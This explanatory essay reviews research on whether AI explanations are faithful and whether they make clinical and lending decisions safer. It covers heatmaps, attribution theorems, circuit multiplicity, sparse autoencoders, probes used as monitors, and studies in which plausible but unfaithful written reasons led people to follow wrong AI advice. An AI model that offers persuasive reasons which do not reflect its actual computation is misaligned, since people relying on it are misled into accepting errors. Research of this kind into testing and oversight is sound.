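For images, the partly readable models are less readable than the table may suggest. The arthritis model by Koh and colleagues (2020) first predicts features that radiologists recognise, such as bone spurs, and then grades the knee from those features. A radiologist can correct a wrong feature and see the grade change, but an opaque network still has to find the bone spurs. The bird model by Rudin and colleagues (2019) compares parts of a photograph, such as a wing, with parts of training images and shows which ones it matched. Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) showed that changes people barely notice, such as noise or image compression, could alter those comparisons, so the network may not measure similarity the way a person would.

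Text is harder still, especially generating it, though sorting documents into categories is manageable. Sun and colleagues (2025) built classifiers that base their decisions on named concepts, and on four standard datasets these came within about one percentage point of a comparable opaque model. For text generation, OpenAI researchers in 2025 trained small language models in which almost all the weights were zero. The circuits these models used for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability, but the researchers estimated that such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power. In February 2026, the company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, which routes its predictions through concepts that people can inspect. The company says it performs in the range of models trained on several times more data. Even if it does, seeing which concepts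 are active falls far short of being able to follow the model's computation.

### Readable models that people misread

People can still misunderstand a readable model. The pneumonia model had 46 inputs, and a hospital would have to check every graph. Somebody who didn't know about the intensive care policy might read the asthma graph as evidence that asthma protects people. London warns that readability can encourage people to mistake an association in the data for a cause they can act on.

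Readable models can also make their users less alert. The Schwartz Reisman Institute describes an experiment in which people were less likely to catch the same obvious errors when a model showed its formula than when it didn't. Readability therefore helps most when experts have time to study the model before release, and is a much weaker safeguard for a nurse who has to act on one score. This resembles Ghassemi's distinction between audits and single decisions, and suggests that a regulator should ask who examined a readable model and what they changed as a result.

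### Where a regulator would have to choose

Both groups think a persuasive explanation of an opaque model is a poor reason to approve it. Rudin's approach also needs performance tests, since a readable model can be inaccurate. London's demand for a clearly defined use would have helped with the asthma rule. If a readable model performs as well as the best opaque one, a regulator can require it without much objection from either group. If no readable model performs well enough, as with most radiographs, the regulator must either rely on tests or refuse approval.

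London and supporters of readable models disagree when a readable model is available but slightly less accurate. Suppose an opaque triage tool catches 92% of urgent patients and a readable one catches 90%. Among 10,000 urgent patients, the readable tool misses 200 more. London would want a strong reason to accept those extra misses. Supporters of readable models could reply that the 92% was measured on past patients, and that the opaque tool may contain its own version of the asthma rule. The regulator would have to decide which side must prove its case. It could require the developer to show that no readable model performs nearly as well, much as the Financial Stability Institute would have banks compare complex models with simpler ones. Or it could require those who prefer the readable tool to show that it prevents enough hidden errors to make up for the 200 extra misses.

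The decision to accept an opaque model should depend partly on the quality of the tests. Opacity is easier to accept if a hospital learns within days which patients were urgent, and if the test patients did not receive special treatment that hid their risk. A readable model is more valuable where mistakes take years to appear, or where past decisions shaped the data. Lending has both problems, because a borrower may take years to default and a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

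## Do published explanations describe the model correctly?

The three views differ first on how often published explanations are right. A developer can reasonably count them as evidence if most are right, but needs either a proof or a way to do without explanations if many are wrong and nobody can tell which. Researchers have tested explanation methods seriously since about 2018. The methods have done much better on narrow claims, such as "covering this marker lowers the score", than on general accounts of how a model works.

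### Grading without an answer key

Nobody has a correct account of what an ordinary trained network computes, so researchers grade explanations with substitute tests, each of which measures something narrower than faithfulness to the model.

The most common substitute is deletion, in which the researcher covers the pixels that the explanation ranks highest and checks whether the output changes more than it does for random pixels. But a radiograph with grey squares on it is unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues tried to avoid this by retraining the network on the altered images. Several popular methods then identified important pixels no better than chance, although the retrained network is not the one that the heatmap was meant to explain. Deletion also works poorly when the evidence is redundant. Suppose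 a classifier flags pneumonia if it detects either fluid or a laterality marker, and one radiograph has both. Covering either one alone changes nothing, so a test that covers one region at a time would give a low score to an explanation that correctly highlights both.

Another check replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers and runs the explanation method again. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't have depended much on what the network learned. If it does change, the method responds to the weights but may still describe them wrongly.

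Researchers can also train a model to rely on a known cue, such as a marker, and check whether the heatmaps show it. This comes closest to checking explanations against a known answer, but only for the kind of cue they planted.

The result of testing a claim about a network's internal components can depend entirely on how the researcher intervenes. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave a small language model ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, and selected 12 neurons that seemed to matter. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for reworded questions and for ten new ones. But replacing the neurons' values with those from other capital questions hardly changed the answers. The neurons had nearly the same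 value whatever the question, so they supplied a steady signal that the model needs. There was no sign that they carried information about particular capitals, which most readers would have inferred from the first test alone.

People can also manipulate explanations, and the scores that researchers give them, on purpose.

### Heatmaps since 2018

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues applied the randomisation test to heatmaps of image classifiers. They replaced the model's weights with random values layer by layer, starting nearest the output. Heatmaps from Grad-CAM changed as they should, and so did those from plain gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in each pixel would affect the score. Heatmaps from guided backpropagation, a popular method that produces crisp outlines of objects, hardly changed until the randomisation reached the layers closest to the image. They had looked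 convincing partly because they traced edges, as a simple edge detector would. Later critics, including Alexander Binder and colleagues in 2023, showed that this version of the test can favour noisy heatmaps, so it is more useful for identifying a bad method than for ranking the others.

Medical heatmaps did poorly too. In 2021, Nishanth Arun and colleagues tested eight heatmap methods on chest X-rays. They checked whether each method's heatmaps located the abnormality, changed when the network's weights were randomised, and stayed similar when the same network was trained again or a different network was used. Every method failed at least one check. In other studies, including the Stanford benchmark, heatmaps usually matched radiologists' outlines less well than a second radiologist did, though this comparison tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

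Explanation methods also often contradict each other. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists in 2022, and 21 said they had seen this in their work. Most had no principled way to resolve it and went with a method they knew or liked. Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure different things. For instance, SHAP compares an applicant with a reference group, while a gradient measures the effect of small changes to that applicant's own data. An applicant whose refusal notice gives "the main reason" can't tell which of these it refers to.

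### What the impossibility theorem proves

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether someone who sees only an attribution can work out how the model would respond to a change. Their theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the gap between this output and the average output over some reference data:

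Σ_j Φ_j = f(x) − E[f(X)]

A method is *linear* if, whenever the model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two common methods, have both properties.

A made-up case with one feature, income, shows the problem with complete attribution methods. Two lending models both give an applicant a score of 0.6, and both average 0.5 over the reference group. Any complete method must therefore attribute +0.1 to her income in both cases. But a slightly higher income would raise her score in the first model and lower it in the second, because the second has a kink that nobody intended. Since the attribution is the same for both models, she can't use it to tell whether a higher income would raise her score. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

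Suppose, then, that a user looks at the attribution and guesses whether the score would rise or fall. Call the user's worst-case chance of being right about rising models the specificity, and about falling models the sensitivity. The theorem states that:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit. The same limit applies to whether the model uses a feature at all, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

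The theorem assumes that the reference data include cases outside the range of changes that the user asks about, which is nearly always true. It also assumes that the family of possible models includes ones that behave in any chosen way near the applicant and differently elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this second assumption. Linear models don't, and most methods describe linear models correctly. The theorem doesn't cover Grad-CAM or LIME.

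The theorem is a worst-case result. It rules out a guarantee over all the models a network could represent, but SHAP may still work on the networks people actually train. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They checked the explanations against each network's actual behavior, which they measured by moving one feature up and down by 10% of its range and rerunning the network. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image result is less damaging than it sounds, because the test changed one pixel at a time and people use heatmaps to judge whole regions. The result for tables is more serious, because lenders use SHAP to explain decisions in terms of individual features.

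As a remedy, they suggest defining the question precisely and then querying the model many times, as a lender does when it changes the debt in a file and reruns the score. Once the lender has done that for every question it cares about, SHAP mainly helps it decide what to test first.

### Inputs that move together

Later theory has mostly confirmed these limits. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete (meaning that it puts every pair of features in order). Suppose a lender's data include both monthly income and annual salary. The lender trains the model twice and gets two equally accurate versions, one relying mostly on income and the other on salary. A faithful ranking must put income first for one version and salary first for the other, so it is unstable. If the ranking stays the same for both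 versions, it either is wrong about at least one of them or ties the two features, which makes it incomplete. The core proof is four lines long, and a computer has checked the formal version.

This is less of an obstacle to certification than the title suggests. An authority that approves one frozen model needs a ranking that is true of that model, and the theorem allows such a ranking. But if the lender retrains the model, the new version may be just as accurate and still produce different reasons for the same applicant, and an examiner could easily mistake the change for a fault in the model or the method.

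Researchers can also repair the claim by scoring groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but proves that scores for groups can succeed. The lender would then report "income" as one reason instead of separating two versions of the same fact. Neighbouring pixels are correlated too, so heatmaps of patches have a similar advantage over heatmaps of pixels.

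### Many circuits for one behaviour

Mechanistic researchers hoped to avoid these problems by switching off components inside the network and observing what changes. They have found a different problem, because several incompatible explanations can pass the same tests.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit in this network on its own, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then counted the ways to interpret each circuit's units as logic gates consistent with the units' activity, and found 536 per circuit on average. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of valid explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one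 valid explanation.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so a circuit has few chances to fail. Networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer valid explanations. But the team also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, so the result doesn't depend on XOR alone.

Méloux and colleagues consider whether it matters that rival circuits can explain the same behaviour. They compare this with physics, where two formulations of classical mechanics describe different entities but predict the same experimental results. Rival circuits, however, may agree on the tested inputs and disagree on others, and an assessor relies on an explanation mainly for inputs that nobody has tested.

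Yavuz looked for the same problem in three real language models with between one and two billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* that requires getting from the film to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. When Yavuz copied the values of 12 neurons from the simpler question "Who is the main character?" into the two-step question, the models began to prefer "Simba". This worked for 28 of 32 questions, and never with random neurons. He then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. For some questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the preference. This happened for 3 of 10 questions in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in the third. It was less common when the model was confident, although he chose the cut-off for confidence after seeing some of the data.

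If either of two sets is enough to change the answer, a correct explanation mentions both, so the rival sets here don't really contradict each other. The danger is that a researcher finds one set and publishes it as the only mechanism, and a developer then disables it without knowing about the other.

### Two analysts, one model

In the largest test of this kind, *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) examined whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would file the same explanation under the EU AI Act. The Act requires technical documentation that covers a system's general logic. The model tested was GPT-2 Small, and the task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Researchers have studied this behaviour more than almost any other.

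An analyst has to choose a method for finding the circuit, a way of switching off components, a score, a rule for the circuit's size and several other settings. Mahale took every option from a published implementation and fixed his plan before the main run. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about how large it was and which layers it mostly used. If p_c is the share of analyses that led to statement *c*, then two random analyses disagree with a probability of about:

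F = 1 − Σ_c p_c²

F, the chance that two analysts would give different statements, was 73%. The most common statement, from 41% of the analyses, attributed the behaviour to a large set of components, mostly in the early layers. The next most common, from 28%, attributed it to a small set, mostly in the late layers. F fell to 59% when all analysts used the same score. It fell to 27% when the statement left out size and only circuits of equal size were compared, so about one pair of analysts in four would still name different layers.

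The headline figure probably overstates the problem. A third of the circuits had only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections. These smallest circuits were right about 51% of the time, roughly the same as guessing between the two names, so a competent analyst would be unlikely to submit one. The largest circuits, with 5,000 or 10,000 connections, all led to the same statement. But random circuits of that size also agree with each other, because they touch every component in the model, so the agreement is not evidence of a discovery. For circuits of 500 to 2,000 connections, the statements differed in 43% to 57% of pairs.

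To check whether the analysts had found the same mechanism and only described it differently, Mahale compared which sentences each circuit got right. The overlap was barely above chance. The circuits did lead to more consistent statements than random circuits of the same size, so the methods detect something. The study covers one model and one task, and Mahale had planned a repeat on a second model but had not yet run it.

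### Sparse autoencoders from different starting points

Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's internal activity as a few active features, start training from random numbers. If they uncover features that the model uses, those starting numbers shouldn't matter much. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random starting numbers. The autoencoders had about 131,000 features each and shared only 30% of them.

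Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, with about 16,000 features each, and a feature from one reappeared in another about 75% of the time. The much smaller number of features may explain part of the difference from the earlier figure. Most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. The unstable ones tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation, and removing them damaged the model's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features also lay in a reproducible region of the network's activity, which suggests that each autoencoder had divided up the same material differently. The team built new autoencoders from the stable features with little loss of accuracy. This is useful for certification, because a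 developer could rely only on features that reappear in nearly every run.

A feature that reappears can still be mislabeled. Researchers usually ask a language model to describe each feature from examples and then score the description. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that these scores often depend heavily on which examples are drawn, and recommends repeating the scoring with new draws before interpreting the scores.

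### Scores that random features also achieve

The tests may still be too easy. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which some components stayed random or nearly random throughout training. If the standard scores measure real discovery, the partly random versions should score much worse.

| What the score measures | Ordinary | Partly random |
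|---|---|---|
| How well the features reproduce the network's activity | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Whether a language model can describe them | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Whether single features match known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Whether editing them changes the intended fact | 0.72 | 0.73 |

One of the crippled autoencoders could still partly learn its features. They had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting directions, where 1 means identical, but a feature can meet that requirement and still have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction it has learned. Even so, a score that barely separates crippled autoencoders from ordinary ones can't support a claim that the features are the model's own.

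Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead. They trained autoencoders on networks with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In the larger networks, descriptions of features from the random copies often scored about as well as those from the trained ones. But features from the random networks mostly responded to single words, while those from trained networks became more abstract in later layers. A random network also preserves much of the structure of its input, so "this feature responds to the word *Tuesday*" may be a true description of one of its features. A high score is therefore not evidence that the network learned something.

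In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues used autoencoder features to detect concepts in 113 datasets and found no consistent advantage over a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the network's activity. A developer who knows what to look for can use the probe instead. Autoencoders may still be useful for finding things nobody thought to look for, but that is harder to measure.

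### Treating an explanation as a test result

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that explanations could become a way to evaluate models, alongside performance tests, if they met three ordinary scientific standards. Their claims should be falsifiable (an experiment could show them to be wrong), reproducible across runs and on new kinds of input, and able to predict failures before anyone observes them. In their view, many current mechanistic explanations fall short of what debugging requires, partly because intervening on a feature can work on one input and fail on a similar one.

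Their example for reproducibility is a translation system that renders "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine *el doctor*. Researchers find a neuron that determines the choice and is active for every doctor in their data. But suppose all the doctors in the data are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron might represent "doctor", which would make the system biased, or "male", which wouldn't. The researchers can't tell which from that data, so they would have to try sentences about female doctors or men who aren't doctors. Real features have also matched an explanation on one dataset but not on another. One marked a model's refusals in chat conversations but failed to do so on ordinary web text.

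Falsifiability is the most useful of the three criteria for an assessor, because it separates explanations worth testing from those that only redescribe the output. Lee, Liu and colleagues think mechanistic claims are more falsifiable than heatmaps, which often make no definite claim. The evidence from circuits and autoencoders supports their doubts about reproducibility.

### Explanations that passed

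Explanation methods have succeeded in tests where the correct answer is known. Tracr, a tool that Google DeepMind researchers released in 2023, compiles a short human-written program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Arthur Conmy and colleagues ran their circuit-finding algorithm on two such networks, and it recovered the right components. This shows that the algorithm can work, but it doesn't give an error rate for real models, because compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones.

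Korznikov and colleagues tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. When all the features were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them and the other three recovered almost none. With a more realistic mixture of common and rare features, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%, although all four reproduced the data about equally well. A developer who measured only that could not have told which design recovered the most features.

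*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in small networks. The networks had learned to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as ways of reordering five objects. A third team, Wilson Wu and colleagues, found that both papers were partly right and produced a fuller account. They used it to prove bounds on the networks' accuracy, guaranteeing at least 95% for nearly half of the networks they had trained. They couldn't get a useful bound from either earlier explanation. This is good evidence that an explanation can be right in detail, at least for networks with one hidden layer.

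These cases resemble the marker swap in the COVID-19 study. Each claim was specific enough for a test to show it was false, and the researchers either knew the answer or intervened to find it. This supports the graded view for narrow claims about a particular model. For a general claim that an explanation covers everything important, the supporters of proof are right that published tests offer little assurance, but so far the proof they want has been achieved only for very small networks.

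### One claim against six demands

A regulator needs an explanation to have more than a good experiment behind it. Suppose a provider filed the most common statement from Mahale's study, that GPT-2 Small completes these sentences with a large set of components, mostly in its early layers. The study is unusually careful, with a plan fixed in advance and public code, so it is fair to check the statement against six things that certifiers commonly ask for.

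| Demand | What the study supplies | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Stated context of use | One model and one type of sentence, but no user and no decision that depends on the statement | Partly |
| Requirement for correct output | A rule for how many analyses must agree, but none for whether the statement is true | No |
| Known error rate | Rates of disagreement only | No |
| Independent replication | Public code and 36 automatic checks, all by the same author | No |
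| Fixed model version | Public weights and recorded software settings | Yes |
| Accountable owner | An author who can correct the paper | No |

Under the agreement rule, an authority picks a tolerance, and the filing passes if enough of the defensible analyses produce the same statement. With a 20% tolerance, at least 80% of the analyses would have to agree, but only 41% did. The rule spares the authority from deciding which analysis is best, but the authority could still approve a false statement if every analyst makes the same mistake.

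Disagreement among the analyses limits how many of them can be correct. If at most one of the nine statements in the study is true, at least 59% of the analyses gave a false one. But two statements might both be true if the network has backup circuits. To judge this, a reader would first need to know whether each statement describes one circuit that can do the task or everything the model uses.

To fill some of the gaps, researchers could run the same combinations of settings on networks with a planted mechanism and count how often the statement is correct. This would give an error rate, but only for networks of that kind. Another team could repeat the study on GPT-2 Small and on a larger model. Researchers could also identify which settings produce circuits that predict the model's behaviour on new sentences, and stop using the other settings.

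Closing the remaining gaps requires an institution. Research can measure an error rate, but somebody with authority has to decide what the statement is for and how often it may be wrong. It was easy to hold the model version constant here because GPT-2's weights are public, but doing so with a supplier's model would require a contract. Any competent team could carry out replications, but at present nobody is responsible for them. Lan and colleagues propose a shared platform where researchers would post replications and failed results, which the field would gradually use to develop guidelines. They point to biology and medicine, which have agreed rules for reporting certain experiments and for grading clinical evidence, and they warn against trusting any such system until people have tested it in practice.

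Even a good platform couldn't make anyone responsible for the statement's accuracy. If the statement turned out to be false, Mahale could correct his paper, but a patient or borrower harmed by a decision that relied on the statement would need a provider who had signed the filing and had a legal duty to answer for it.

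## Does a correct explanation make decisions safer?

Even if a provider finds a true explanation and accepts legal responsibility for it, the explanation protects nobody until software or a person uses it to prevent a mistake. Software might detect an error inside the model and correct it before the output appears. Otherwise, a person has to read the explanation and decide whether to accept the output.

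### A probe that outperforms its model

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested automatic correction on medical triage. They gave two language models 400 short messages about patients and asked whether each described a hazard that needed action, such as an overdose or a dangerous drug interaction. A panel of physicians judged that 144 did. One model, Qwen 2.5 7B, caught 65 of these hazards (45%). The other, Steerling-8B, caught 51 (35%) but also flagged 30% of the 256 harmless messages, so it could barely tell hazardous messages from harmless ones.

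The team then trained a linear probe on Qwen's internal activity, using the physicians' judgements as the correct answers. The probe had an AUC of 98.2%, so it nearly always scored a hazardous message above a harmless one.

Basu and colleagues subtract 45% from 98.2% to report a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its behaviour, but the two figures measure different things. The 98.2% is the probe's AUROC, which describes how well it ranks messages, whereas 45% is the share of hazards that the model reported. A classifier can rank cases well and still miss most of the positive ones if its threshold is too high, as the X-ray classifier did with lung oedema at Stanford. Accuracy is a fairer comparison. The probe was right about 96% of the messages and the model about 70%.

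### Four attempts at correction

The team tried four ways to make the models report more of the hazards. Steerling-8B has 33,732 named concepts, and the team set the 20 most closely associated with each type of hazard to chosen values. For Qwen, the team trained a sparse autoencoder and amplified the 20 features most associated with hazards. In the other two methods, the team took the average internal activity for hazards that Qwen caught, subtracted the average for hazards that Qwen missed, and added a multiple of the difference while Qwen wrote its answer. One method did this at layer 22 of the network and the other at layer 23.

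| Method | Misses corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Named concepts, best setting | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts, for comparison | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Difference added at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Difference added at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The named concepts worked no better than random ones, and their best setting switched the hazard concepts off. This suggests that any disturbance would have changed the answers in much the same way. The last method did best, raising the number of hazards caught from 65 to 80, but that was still only 56% of the total.

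Even that result may be too favourable. The team calculated the difference from the same 144 hazards it then tried to correct. It also doesn't report how often the altered model raised false alarms, and a change that made Qwen recommend urgent care for everyone would correct misses too. The method does seem to have a specific effect, since a random change of strength 5 corrected 3 misses and lost 9 correct detections. However, the team ran out of computing time before it could repeat this comparison at strength 10.

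The autoencoder's result is weak evidence in the other direction. The team trained it only on these 400 messages, which contain 62,662 tokens (words or parts of words), or fewer than four for each of its 16,384 features. On average, 1,455 features were active at once, far more than the short list that people hope to read. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. A fault in the set-up is another possible reason for the zeros, because their method also replaces a layer's activity with the autoencoder's imperfect copy, which would normally alter at least a few answers.

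### What the probe may have learned

A physician wrote 200 of the 400 messages, and 132 of those (66%) described hazards. The other 200 were real messages from Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and only 12 (6%) described hazards. A probe could therefore do well by detecting the physician's writing style. If it labelled every physician-written message a hazard and every real one harmless, it would be right 320 times out of 400, with an AUROC of about 83%.

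The probe was right about 385 times, so it must have correctly classified at least 65 of the 80 messages for which the source points to the wrong answer. Writing style therefore can't explain all of its success. But its 15 or so errors could include all 12 hazards in the real messages, which are the cases a hospital would care about most. The published accuracy figures don't rule this out because they combine the two sources.

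The probe was also 95.5% accurate at the first layer, where the network has done little beyond encoding the words, so words such as "overdose" may be enough to identify many of the hazards. The probe learned from hundreds of labelled messages, while the language model had only its instructions. The experiment shows that a trained classifier can find most hazards from the model's activity, which is a weaker claim than saying the model knows about them.

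The model's 45% is probably too low as well. The team's software counted a detection only if the answer contained certain phrases, such as "call your doctor". Qwen was writing for a care coordinator and often recommended contacting the patient's provider instead. A better version of the software found that Qwen had caught 73% of the hazards. Basu and colleagues argue that the flaw doesn't bias their results because it affects the original and altered answers equally. The flaw could still bias the results if a method changed only an answer's phrasing, because switching to "call your doctor" would count as a correction.

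Both models are small (about 7 and 8 billion parameters), and better methods may work on larger ones. But nothing in the experiment supports the assumption that software that can find an error inside a model can also repair it. Basu and colleagues also suggest using the probe as a separate monitor that sends doubtful cases to a person. This looks more promising, partly because developers can test the monitor on real messages, as they would any other classifier, without a theory of how the model works.

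### Clinicians who could see the flaw

A monitor only helps if the person who receives its warning makes a good decision. In 2022 and 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues ran a randomised study with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to test whether explanations help clinicians catch a bad model. They read descriptions and looked at X-rays of patients with respiratory failure, then judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

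The team had also deliberately trained biased models. The University of Michigan describes one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted bones outside the lungs, since low bone density is a sign of age. They showed the flaw clearly enough for a clinician to reject the prediction. Yet biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. The difference could easily be due to chance, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The study doesn't rule out a modest benefit, but even a 7.2-point improvement would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without the AI.

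### How a plausible reason increases over-reliance

*Show me the evidence* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, or leaving a decision to an AI when that is inappropriate. Under-reliance means overriding good advice. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites controlled studies of second-opinion systems in which under-reliance was the more common and more serious failure. An explanation that makes people more willing to follow an AI can therefore improve their decisions, but it may also make them more willing to follow wrong advice.

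People usually can't tell whether the advice they receive is right, so they judge it partly by whether the reason sounds sensible. That works badly if the software can produce a sensible-sounding reason for any answer. In an experiment reported in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an AI mistook a harmless but irregular mole for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The written explanation was that the two halves of the mole didn't match. Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, so a reader without medical training had little reason to object.

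In the experiment, 623 participants without medical training each classified 12 images of skin as melanoma or a harmless mole, with and without an AI's help. The AI was always right about ten images and wrong about two. The table shows how much its help changed the participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
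| With a Grad-CAM heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The explanations that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Compared with the answer alone, written reasons added 4.8 points in the first case and cost another 6.5 in the second. If *p* is the share of cases in which the AI is right, written reasons improve average accuracy when:

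4.8p > 6.5(1 − p)

Written reasons improve accuracy on average when *p*, the share of AI outputs that are correct, is above about 58%. The AI in the experiment was right 83% of the time, so the reasons helped on average. In the three-site X-ray study, only 34% to 53% of the flags were correct. If the same effects applied to those flags, written reasons would make readers less accurate than the flags alone. The average also counts all mistakes equally, although a missed melanoma is much worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

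A separate language model, GPT-4V, wrote these reasons to fit the classifier's answer, so they didn't describe the classifier's computation. The experiment therefore measures the effect of plausible explanations, not faithful ones. The participants had no way to know that the reasons were unfaithful, and most patients using such an app would have no way to know either.

### Experience is only partial protection

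Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, in which they had to name the skin disease themselves. The physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, even when it gave convincing reasons, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a Columbia DBMI article about the version of the study published in August 2026. Medical students given the same task deferred to wrong advice more often.

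The comparison with the public offers limited reassurance because wrong advice could not lower the physicians' accuracy by much. Without AI, their first choice was right in only 11.5% of cases, while the public started from about 70% on the easier task. The comparison with students is more informative because both groups did the same task, and it suggests that experience helps.

Experience helped less in a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. The researchers gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The suggestions came without explanations, so the results show how serious over-reliance could remain if explanations did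 nothing to reduce it. However, the researchers had made up the suggestions, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong, which may be more than a hospital would tolerate.

In the study by Xu and colleagues, physicians also deferred more to the AI if they saw its answer before forming their own opinion, particularly when it came with written reasons. Yet earlier research on diagnostic software found that suggestions improve accuracy when they come early and hardly at all when they come late. Both findings could be true if early advice influences doctors more, whether it is right or wrong. A hospital that makes doctors decide first would then prevent some errors but lose some of the benefit of correct advice.

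### Telling good advice from bad

An explanation works as a safeguard only if it helps people both accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, report one of the most favourable results. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI, with an AI's answer, with a list of five possible diagnoses, or with an answer and step-by-step reasoning. The group given reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than the group without AI and 7.2 points higher than the group that saw only an answer.

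Some of this gain may come from better answers. The AI got about 16 of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step and about 15 when it just answered. The reasoning still helped after a statistical adjustment for this, but it made no significant difference in cases where the AI was right in every format or wrong in every format. The radiologists also followed about 30% of the wrong answers that came with reasoning, roughly the same as without it. They followed right answers slightly more often when the reasoning contained errors (94.0%) than when it was correct (90.8%). So the reasoning probably led them to accept more good advice, but there is little sign that they used it to detect bad advice.

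*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes a similar pattern for an AI that combines several kinds of data. Explanations increased how often people followed correct advice, from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

Citations can be persuasive in the same way, although they support an answer rather than describe how the model reached it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions and could revise their answers after seeing an AI's answers and sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 of their mistakes but replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

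In 48 cases, a physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to support it. These are small numbers, and Chanda and colleagues didn't control which sources looked supportive. Physicians already persuaded by the AI's answer may have read its sources more generously, so the citations may not have caused all of the difference.

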